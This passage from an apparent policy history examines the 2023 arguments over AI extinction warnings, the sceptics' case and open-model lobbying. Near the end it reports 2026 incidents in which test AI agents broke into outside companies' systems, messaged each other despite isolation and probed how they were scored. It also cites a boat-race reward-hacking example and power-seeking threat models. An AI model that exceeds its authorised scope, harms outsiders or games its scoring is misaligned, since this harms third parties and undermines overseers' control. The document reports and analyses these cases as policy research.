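| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

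Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one of those is significant. The other is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. This fall narrowly missed significance, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. The comparison is imperfect because participants in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, while those in the third rated all of them. The third experiment's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is still possible.

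The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi wrote more cautiously that they did not find "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Their other main finding is firmer. Participants in the third experiment considered AI both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so, even after reading about extinction. They rated the potential impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

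The experiments' design limits what anyone can conclude about 2023. Participants read five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers that year had months of coverage. By February 2024 the control group had also lived through that coverage, so the experiments measured the effect of a little more of it. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank risks or sign a petition, but they based their published test of distraction on participants' ratings of their concern about each danger on separate scales. Someone can rate every danger as serious and still have time to write to a legislator about only one of them.

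The experiments used participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and were not designed to study officials. *Nature*'s editors were worried about regulation, which depends on a small number of busy people whom lobbyists try to influence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions that set agendas and allocate funds. Hoes also qualified her claim, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

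Arvind Narayanan, who had made the argument in 2023, publicly admitted in response to the paper that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments were not the reason. He thought that extinction warnings had not distracted either individuals or the coalitions that try to influence policy.

### Which warnings move people to act

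Extinction warnings may not draw attention away from present harms if they barely interest people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents to see which had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations and take extinction risk seriously. They hoped that campaigns about everyday worries would create public demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. To explain the poor result, they suggested that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations come from earlier psychological research, not from the message test, which shows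 only which themes did well.

Trippenbach and colleagues compared how persuasive different messages were, but did not test whether one distracted people from another. To do that, they would have had to show people the extinction message and then see whether a message about jobs worked less well. Their result is still indirectly relevant, because a subject that most people ignore cannot take much of their attention from anything else. They also reported that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, even after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

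This does not resolve the concern that extinction warnings distract officials from present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public does not rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly decide how it is handled. In their survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. A warning that had little effect on the public could still have influenced a prime minister who heard it from three chief executives.

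### What officials wrote and talked about

No study appears to have compared how often officials dealt with present harms before and after the spring of 2023, which would be the obvious test. Ideally, it would also include a government that heard fewer warnings. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still a small field. The paper mentions one analysis of news coverage that separates existential risk from immediate risks, but sorting articles this way doesn't show whether one subject displaced the other. Three studies do examine what officials said or wrote.

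Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found three recurring ideas that senators and industry witnesses shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead. In her account, these ideas drew attention away from present harms. Sam Altman talked about curing cancer, and senators repeated such hopes with fewer qualifications than the witnesses had used.

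Leach's findings suggest a different cause from the one the critics named. If senators neglected present harms because they expected AI to cure cancer, then optimists distracted them more than people who warned of extinction did. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had both signed the pause letter, and both testified at the second hearing. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said there that he did not think a pause was going to happen. The same witness could give both kinds of message, as Russell did when he also told the senators that human-level AI might be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Present harms were on the agenda too, since two of the six hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes. Leach did not count how much time each subject took, and extinction may have crowded out other matters in ways that her method could not detect.

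State governments paid even less attention to extinction. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares every risk mentioned in the 18 published reports by state AI committees with a database of research literature on AI risk. All but one of the reports seem to date from 2023 or later. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61% of the state reports. AI pursuing its own goals against human interests appeared in none, compared with 48% of the literature. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 13% of the state reports according to the paper's text, or 16% according to its table, compared with 57% of the literature.

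Concern about extinction clearly did not draw these committees away from discrimination. But state committees deal with schools, public benefits and local employers, so they had less reason than the White House to take up a global catastrophe. Their reports are better evidence that AI's benefits competed with present harms for attention. Like the senators in Leach's study, the committees gave more space to benefits than to risks in almost every area, and they discussed many of the risks only briefly. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry and three from civic groups.

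At the federal level, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used ratings of how 684 documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never became law, covered 24 risks. Security weaknesses, unreliable systems and failures of governance came up often. Environmental harm and the devaluation of human work, which the critics cared about, rarely came up, but neither did some speculative risks, such as the dangers of many AI systems interacting. The pattern fits a government that prefers technical problems to social ones at least as well as one preoccupied with extinction.

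Hung and colleagues combined six years of documents, so their totals cannot show whether anything changed after the pause letter. Their ratings also call for caution because a language model assigned them, and researchers had compared several models with human experts on only six documents. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which draws on the same project, warns against trusting the high ranking of "governance failure" because the model interpreted the term poorly.

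### Money and staff

Extinction warnings most plausibly distract from present harms where resources are fixed, as officials' working hours are. For example, the team preparing the British summit had an agenda that largely excluded present harms. But no published study seems to have tracked how government budgets, research grants or staff were split between types of AI risk through 2023.

The Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after a grant of $570,000 over five years in 2021. In the same month it gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. These increases suggest that the critics did not immediately lose funding. They do not show what the critics would have received without the extinction warnings, and foundations can take many months to change their priorities. Ford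 is also a private foundation with a long interest in social justice, so its grants are a poor guide to what a science ministry would do.

### Whether the two concerns help each other

Some people argue that concern about extinction strengthens concern about present harms. A legislator frightened of AI may support rules that help with both. Swoboda and colleagues thought attention to existential risk could increase attention to other risks, and pointed to steady or rising Google searches for AI ethics. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment offers some support, because reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. The effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant in their third experiment.

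The best example of a policy that addresses both kinds of risk is the executive order of October 2023, which covers bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. If extinction warnings had driven present harms off the White House's agenda, the order would be expected to omit them. Narayanan cited it as an early case in which the AI safety and AI ethics camps had benefited from each other, despite being generally unwilling to work together.

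The AI Bill of Rights had already put present harms on that agenda, which weakens the example. ChatGPT's popularity could also have increased official interest in every kind of risk, so attention to extinction and to present harms could have grown together without either helping the other. Present harms might have received still more space if nobody had mentioned extinction. To show that the warnings helped, someone would need to identify a protection against present harms that officials added because they feared catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues cite the order's coverage of bias and fraud, but they do not trace any of it to such a fear.

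## Scientists who told governments that extinction risk was not credible

Yann LeCun, who in 2023 was Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, did not take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed the extinction statement. The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes him calling fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, took a similar view, as did more than 1,300 people who signed a letter to the British government that summer. These sceptics were mostly enthusiastic about AI, and they wanted governments to regulate its uses and leave research and models largely alone.

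### LeCun's argument

LeCun argued that existing language models are much less intelligent than they sound, that a more intelligent machine would not want power, and that engineers would learn to make such machines safe while building them.

Yann LeCun explained the weakness of language models to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he wrote that developers train these models to fill in missing words, which teaches them to represent the meaning, style and syntax of text. He admitted that the results had surprised him, but he thought the models' fluency made people overestimate their ability to reason. He pointed out that a child easily learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which no robot could yet do.

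At the hearing LeCun went further and said that language models cannot plan. To plan, a system has to predict the results of its possible actions and choose between them, so it needs some model of how the world works. According to the transcript published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023), he said that language models retrieve plans from their training data and adapt them, which he described as "more kind of memory retrieval". He said that only programs for games such as Go, poker and Diplomacy could really plan. A month later, PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reported his view that AI had less capacity to learn than a cat.

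LeCun expected later systems to overcome these weaknesses. He told the senators that machines able to plan in the real world would probably arrive within a decade. He also asked them to imagine human-level AI "a decade or two from now", when everyone would have a staff of artificial assistants, possibly smarter than they were. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, had told another Senate panel in July that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would match human abilities, once thought to be decades or even centuries away. LeCun and his fellow prizewinners therefore differed little on whether such machines were coming. They disagreed about whether people could control them, and GPT-4's failings are weak evidence on that question.

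LeCun was confident mainly because he believed that intelligence does not create a desire to rule. He had argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct behind the urge to dominate. Fortune (2023) reported in June that he regarded fear of a takeover as a "projection of human nature" onto machines. "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," he told the Financial Times in October, as quoted in Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character*. He gave Albert Einstein as an example of a very clever person without that desire.

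The argument that AI would have no instinct for power is a good answer to films about robots that hate people, but a weaker one to researchers who study control. Most of them do not assume that AI would enjoy power. They worry that a system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire money or computers, because these help with most goals. This problem exists whether or not AI has instincts. Stuart Russell described it to senators as keeping power, forever, over entities more powerful than ourselves, according to *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023).

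Another witness at LeCun's hearing, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, described an AI system that programmers had rewarded for scoring points in a boat race. It learned that it could score most by crashing the boat, although nobody had given it an urge to crash. The example shows how a badly chosen goal can produce behaviour that nobody wanted, although a video game is very different from a struggle for survival.

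LeCun expected engineers to fix such mistakes. He proposed "objective-driven AI", which would plan its answers to satisfy constraints and guardrails, and which he thought would be easier to control than a language model. In Time's *Yann LeCun*, he compared the work ahead to the history of jet travel. He said that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and that decades of careful engineering made airliners extremely safe. He also expected that a dangerous system would run in a data centre with an off switch.

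The comparison with aircraft does not clearly support light regulation. Airliners became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and governments barred manufacturers from selling planes that had not passed inspection. People who fear extinction would add that nobody can investigate a crash that kills everyone. Doug Belshaw, who writes about technology and education, thought it laughable to rely on giving AI systems moral character when people had so easily got around the safeguards on existing models.

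### What the senators heard

LeCun's written testimony does not mention extinction. Before the committee, he mainly defended the open release of AI models, which he presented as the best way to make AI safe and give more people access to it. He argued that outsiders could test an open model and find its faults, and that American companies would advance faster by sharing their work. He did not want Congress to require openness, and he accepted that some models should stay private, but he said open models should not be "regulated out of existence".

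LeCun described how Meta had prepared its Llama 2 model for release. Staff removed the most toxic material from the training data, and a separate team spent thousands of hours trying to make the model produce harmful output. Hackers at the DEF CON security conference then attacked it, and Meta offered rewards to anyone who reported further weaknesses. LeCun added that developers had been releasing open language models for three years without the predicted harm. That record was real, but it was short and came from models much weaker than those people worried about.

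Most of the senators' questions were about nearer dangers than extinction. The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, said that AI most immediately threatens trust in elections and financial markets (transcript in Hendrix 2023, *Senate Hearing Addressing the National Security Implications of AI*). He told LeCun that talk of "democratizing access" reminded him of the early social media companies, which had promised to add guardrails later. When Warner asked whether anyone should trust companies to test their own products, LeCun replied, "That's why we have regulations," and gave driver assistance and medical imaging as examples. LeCun also argued that well-meaning people with AI outnumber malicious ones and have more resources. Ding answered that accidents can happen even when everyone means well.

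Senator Jon Ossoff was more sympathetic to LeCun. He thought the discussion already gave too much weight to risk and might hold back useful technology. Senator John Cornyn asked why the government should regulate AI at all when it already regulated the industries that use it. Neither senator seems to have got his view from LeCun, since Ossoff stated his before questioning LeCun and Cornyn put his question to Ding.

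### The British Computer Society's letter

The British Computer Society, now called BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, put the sceptical view to a government much more directly. Its *Sign our open letter on the future of AI* is addressed to "UK Government and Industry". The letter's first sentence states that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and describes AI becoming a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". The signatories wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards, with a code of conduct, international collaboration and properly funded regulation.

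BCS invited signatures from 7 June 2023, the day Rishi Sunak announced the AI safety summit, and had more than 1,370 when it published the letter on 18 July. The signatories included Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of information, and Fortune (2023) reported that company founders and chief executives had also signed. The pause letter eventually had more than twenty times as many names, though neither total is evidence about the risk. The BCS letter is three sentences long and gives no reason for thinking that AI could not threaten humanity. The organisers of the extinction statement gave no reasons for their position either.

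Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI. BCS is a professional body that awards chartered status to computing specialists, so it would have had a natural role in such a scheme. It also wanted governments to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself, and thought a pause would only help bad actors who ignored it.

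There is little evidence that the BCS letter affected the government. Ministers had already chosen light regulation in March, before BCS asked anyone to sign, and they kept the summit's focus on frontier AI afterwards. Sunak may have meant the signatories when he acknowledged the doubters in his October speech, but LeCun had told the Financial Times much the same thing a week earlier.

### Who would gain from licensing

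In that Financial Times interview, LeCun also accused other companies of wanting "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". He attributed the demands for regulation to a "superiority complex" among leading companies that believed only they could be trusted to develop AI safely. On 29 October, three days before the Bletchley summit, he wrote in a post reproduced by DailyAI that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying".

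Ng made the same accusation in the Australian Financial Review. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he thought some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source developers. He said that two bad ideas, that AI could end civilisation and that developers should face burdensome licensing, together produced the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring a licence to build AI. In December he again told a U.S. Senate forum that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped" (*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, 2023).

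Both men gave roughly the same account of how companies could profit from fear of AI. Companies warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, and frightened governments respond by requiring a licence or approval before anyone trains or releases a powerful model. Start-ups and developers who publish open weights struggle to meet the conditions, so the large companies with closed models face fewer competitors. LeCun feared that a few firms in the United States and China would end up controlling people's "entire digital diet".

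The economic part of this argument is sound, but the evidence about motives was much weaker. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) noted that Ng did not name any company. LeCun named three executives, but the posts that journalists quoted do not cite a meeting, a draft law or a lobbying document. The best public evidence was probably Altman's Senate testimony in May, in which he proposed licences for the most capable models. However, in August AI Now and its partners had accused the same industry of lobbying privately against accountability. If they were right, the companies did not want strict rules, unless they hoped to choose those rules themselves.

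LeCun's employer, Meta, also had something to gain. It was the largest company giving away its models, and licensing would have threatened that strategy. His testimony weakens the contrast he drew between openly released AI and control by a few companies. He told the senators that only large companies could afford to train a model like Llama, and wrote that a shared open model was preferable to "dozens of companies building many different AI models". A handful of firms might therefore still build the underlying systems in the future he preferred, though many more people could inspect and adapt them.

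### The replies of Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio

Hassabis responded on 31 October, the day before the summit. According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, he said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He listed near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term risk of being unable to control very capable systems. He argued that governments should start discussing the last of these early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". This is a reasonable case for acting early, but it does not rebut the charge of self-interest. DeepMind was closely advising the British government on AI at the time, so it had the kind of access that made people suspicious.

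Hinton pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat, which did not fit Ng's theory of a plot by large technology companies. Bengio was a professor who ran an academic institute in Montreal, and Russell also worked at a university. None of the three had an AI company to protect. Some of the biggest technology companies were not spreading the fear either, including LeCun's employer and Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, largely dismissed the existential threat in an interview with WIRED in June.

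LeCun then changed the accusation. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research and protect their business. This version is more plausible because sincere scientists can supply an argument that a company later uses for profit. But it gives governments no reason to think the scientists are wrong about the danger, and it leaves them with the practical problem of writing safety rules that do not shut out small developers.

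The companies' interest in regulation is easier to document now than it was in 2023. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis spent months building support for a standards body, briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories. He modelled it on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulatory organisation. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), published two days later, notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Ng predicted this effect, but it does not show that the companies invented the danger to bring it about.

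### Where the sceptics and the ethics researchers parted

LeCun and Ng sometimes sounded much like the ethics researchers when they talked about extinction. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal and chief adviser to the AI Now Institute, said in the same week that belief in existential risk was a "quasi-religious ideology" that large technology companies used to promote their products. Sarah Myers West of AI Now had said in July that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". At the Senate hearing, LeCun cited Arvind Narayanan's work on misinformation.

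These scientists wanted different things from governments. AI Now and the DAIR researchers wanted governments to impose binding duties on the companies that build models. LeCun welcomed common standards for transparency and testing, and praised the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in July. But he told the Financial Times that regulating research and development was "incredibly counterproductive". Ng said he supported "thoughtful regulation" as long as it did not stunt innovation.

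LeCun and the ethics researchers were far apart in practice, as his exchange with Senator Ron Wyden shows. Wyden had proposed a law requiring companies to test their AI for bias affecting, for example, where people can buy a house or what healthcare they receive. This was the kind of present harm that the ethics researchers wanted Congress to address. When Wyden asked whether Meta would support his bill, LeCun said that he agreed with its basic principles but did not know the details, and offered to put Wyden in touch with colleagues. The following month, Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* criticised LeCun for ignoring the disruption that AI had already caused.

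LeCun's advice would have led to fewer rules for the companies that make models, while AI Now's would have led to more. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also preferred to regulate products, were somewhere in between. An official who heard that "the critics" rejected the extinction framing therefore could not have known from that alone what to do next.

Most of the sceptics' accusations also came too late to affect that autumn's decisions. LeCun named the three executives one day before Biden signed the executive order, and the press was still reporting Ng's comments when the summit opened. Only LeCun's testimony and the BCS letter reached officials early enough to have much chance of changing the order or the summit declaration.

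### LeCun's claims after the events of 2026

In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that LeCun still did not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis partly agrees. Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in January that he saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, within the decade. But he did not expect it to come from models built exactly like today's. His example shows that someone can doubt current designs and still worry about losing control of their successors.

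Later evidence has weakened the narrower claim that language models cannot plan. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, though it warns that its tests are unreliable beyond that length. A system can hardly finish such work without choosing steps and correcting them when they fail. LeCun could fairly reply that most of these tasks involve software, where a computer can check its own results, and that today's agents combine a language model with tools and further training. His dishwasher example is still a better test of whether a machine understands the physical world.

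Several incidents in 2026 bear on his other arguments. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that hundreds of agents had taken part and exchanged messages, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

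LeCun was right that machines do not need to want power, and nothing in METR's account suggests that these agents did. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored, and they behaved much more like Ding's boat than like the Terminator. But LeCun meant his argument to be reassuring, and these agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task, without any apparent urge to dominate anyone.

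The incidents also fit poorly with his comparison to aircraft. He assumed that engineers would find faults in testing, before anyone else was at risk, but in these cases the tests themselves harmed outsiders. An off switch helps only if somebody knows to use it. According to OpenAI, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

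None of this shows that AI could cause human extinction. The agents broke into computers, and OpenAI was able to contain them once it knew what had happened. To threaten everyone's survival, a system would have to resist containment for a long time and have a means of killing people on an enormous scale, and these incidents provide no evidence of either. But they make it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, because the companies lost control of their agents for a while during ordinary work. Neither LeCun's argument nor these incidents can establish how much longer a more capable system could stay out of control.

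## Open-source advocates' appeals to governments in late 2023

When Yann LeCun defended open models before the Senate in September 2023, he was speaking largely for the strategy of his employer, Meta. By early December, many others had joined him. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had organised a public statement, venture investors had written to President Biden, two European start-ups had lobbied their governments, and Meta and IBM had founded an alliance of more than 50 organisations. Nearly all of this happened after Biden signed the executive order on 30 October, too late to change it. But the US Commerce Department had not yet decided what to advise about open models, and the EU had not yet settled how its AI Act would treat them.

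### Why the proposals threatened open models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what customers ask for, block people who misuse it, correct faults and switch the model off. A developer who publishes the weights gives up these powers, because anyone can copy them and run the model privately. Most of the measures proposed in 2023 to prevent a catastrophe assumed that developers still had these powers.

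The day after Biden signed the executive order, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani published *What the executive order means for openness in AI*. They doubted that licensing would work for long, because training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper and a government would have to watch more and more people. In their view, severe enough liability for what others did with a developer's models "would amount to a ban on releasing model weights". Requiring watermarks on all model output would have the same effect, since users of an open model can remove the watermarking.

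Compute thresholds cause a different problem. They cover any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, which officials can estimate before anyone knows what the model can do. But once the weights are public, someone else can fine-tune the model by training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour a great deal, yet it takes far less computation than the original training and would never come near the threshold.

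Governments had received proposals to regulate AI models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted licences, liability and registration for the models. A paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, recommended licences, liability, audits and, in some cases, not releasing a model at all.

### The senators' letter about LLaMA

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had been worried about open models since at least 6 June, when they wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (US Senate, 2023). In February, Meta had offered its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved, and within days someone had put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

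The senators conceded much of the case for openness. They wrote that outside experts could find and fix weaknesses, and that open models might stop a few corporations from dominating AI. But they argued that a company can update a model it controls, whereas LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors". They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. They accused Meta of releasing the model without any meaningful assessment of the risks. Among other things, they asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through its own servers and whether it had a policy on which models to keep private.

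The senators' letter covers fraud, malware, harassment and obscene images, and does not mention extinction. Someone concerned only with present harms could therefore also want to restrict open models, so defeating the extinction framing would not have protected those models from regulation. The senators' example was weak, though, because a fraudster can write a begging letter without help. LLaMA's answer shows that it had few safeguards, but not that it would increase fraud.

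Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, and Meta went on to release Llama 2 for commercial use in July. It also published a statement of support for its "open approach" (Meta, 2023). The listed backers included the heads of the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the data company Scale AI, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and academics from several countries. The statement appeared about three months before the executive order, early enough to have influenced it.

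### The appeals that followed the order

| Date in 2023 | Who made the appeal | Some of their supporters | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October | Mozilla | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Joy Buolamwini, Amba Kak | More independent research, public scrutiny and new entrants |
| 1 November | Meta, through Nick Clegg | – | Rules for uses of AI and no premature legislation |
| 3 November | Andreessen Horowitz | LeCun and the heads of Mistral, Replit and Shopify | Talks on rules that leave room for open-source AI |
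| November | Mistral and Aleph Alpha | French, German and Italian governments | Lighter EU rules for foundation models |
| 5 December | IBM and Meta | More than 50 companies, universities and agencies | Open development of AI |

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. The signatories admitted that open models can be abused, but said that proprietary ones can be too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the belief that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

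Ng and LeCun, who thought the danger of extinction far-fetched, signed the statement alongside ethics researchers such as Buolamwini, Kak and Arvind Narayanan, and two serving ministers, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan. The signatories could agree partly because they asked for very little. They acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release and manage open models, and they took no position on licensing, liability or thresholds. Officials who accepted the whole statement would still have had to decide, for example, whether Meta should be liable for misuse of LLaMA.

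On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Hogg (2023) reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* that Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, had likened the alarm about AI to an earlier "moral panic" over video games. According to The New Daily (2023), Clegg told BBC radio that the summit was worthwhile but that speculation should not crowd out "proximate challenges", and he mentioned the coming elections in Britain and the United States. He also thought it more sensible to regulate the uses of AI than the technology itself. The distraction argument suited Meta, since rules about uses would fall mostly on other companies. His public remarks came too late to influence the Declaration, which governments issued that day.

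Open-source advocates got a longer hearing in Parliament. In November 2023, Meta's Rob Sherman and witnesses from Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, later said the government must not take sides between open and closed technology, as reported in Computing's *'Open source must be part of AI future', Lords committee*.

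Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Biden dates from 3 November, according to *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024). The signatories feared that the order would stifle innovation, and offered to discuss rules under which open-source AI could flourish. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Press Herald. He believed that most AI engineers were a "silent majority" who had stayed out of politics. Tobi Lütke of Shopify had tweeted after the order came out that "AI regulation is a terrible idea".

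The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched on 5 December, was more of a coalition than a petition. It named CERN, the Linux Foundation, many universities, NASA and the US National Science Foundation among its founding members and collaborators. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had not joined. Advocates of openness could now point to hospitals, laboratories and public agencies as well as to Meta, though joining did not commit NASA to a view on how Congress should regulate open models.

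### Scrutiny, competition and security

Advocates often compared open models with open-source software, where thousands of programmers can read the code and report its faults. The comparison holds for research, because outsiders who have the weights can examine a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later, which they cannot do if a company may change or withdraw the model at any time. It is much weaker for repairs. When programmers fix a fault in a web browser, users install the new version to protect themselves, but a criminal with an old copy of a language model has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

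Weights are also much harder to read than code, because they are billions of numbers and researchers can explain only some of what those numbers do. Andreessen Horowitz nevertheless claimed in its letter that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its conclusions. Casado and another signatory, the programmer John Carmack, later admitted that this was false. Even without that claim, there is a good argument for letting outsiders study open models, but they may not find every danger.

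The competition argument was stronger. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, did not want governments to "preemptively anoint winners" through rules that only the largest firms could satisfy. Businesses were already building products on open models without paying OpenAI, Google or Anthropic for access. In a Wall Street Journal article republished by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the investors alleged that the "true purpose" of AI regulation was to suppress open-source competition. Like others who made the regulatory capture argument, they lacked evidence about motives. They also had an interest of their own, because a firm that invests in start-ups benefits when start-ups have fewer rules to follow. A government worried about small firms can still regulate AI by setting a threshold that only the largest models reach.

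On security, Narayanan and colleagues made a better case than the investors did. Because they did not expect governments to keep capable AI away from bad actors, they wanted governments to protect possible targets. For example, software companies can use automated tools to find and fix faults before release, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can check who is buying it. The researchers thought that controlling dangerous materials "may be far more feasible than controlling access to AI".

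This works best where someone controls the target and can strengthen it. It helps less when a stranger puts a woman's face into a pornographic image, one of the abuses the senators had mentioned, because she has no flaw to fix. Defenders also need time, but a public release gives attackers the model on the same day as defenders.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave the most important reply to the advocates when he said that after a release "you have no real recourse to pull it back anymore". The investors quoted this remark in order to dispute it. Developers can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but Narayanan and colleagues accepted that this is less useful than in a closed model, because bad actors can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The investors' complaint about suppressed competition does not refute Hassabis's point, because he could be right about recall even if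 his company would profit from the rules.

A government that wrongly restricts a harmless open model can reverse its decision, after some harm to researchers and small companies, but one that wrongly permits the release of a dangerous model cannot undo it, because nobody can recall a released model. This does not show that any particular model is dangerous, and how much weight it deserves depends on how much more harm people could do with the open model than they already can with search engines, textbooks and closed models.

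### Section 4.6 and the Commerce Department's report

Biden had left this question open. In section 4.6 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), he recognised "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", such as the removal of safeguards, when the weights of a dual-use foundation model are widely available. In the order, that term means a large general model that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult companies, academics and civil society and report back with recommendations.

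The order did impose one reporting duty that could affect open developers. Companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report their safety test results and how they protected the weights from theft, a requirement that fit poorly with plans to release the weights publicly. But Narayanan and colleagues noted that every open model released so far was well below 10²⁶ operations. They found no licensing or liability provisions in the order and thought it was, on balance, good news for openness.

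The investors' alarm therefore seems exaggerated, at least for 2023. The following February, Ben Horowitz, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, was still telling Axios (2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". For open models, the order mainly set up a consultation. He had better reason to worry about later steps, since officials could lower the threshold or use the reports as a first step towards licences.

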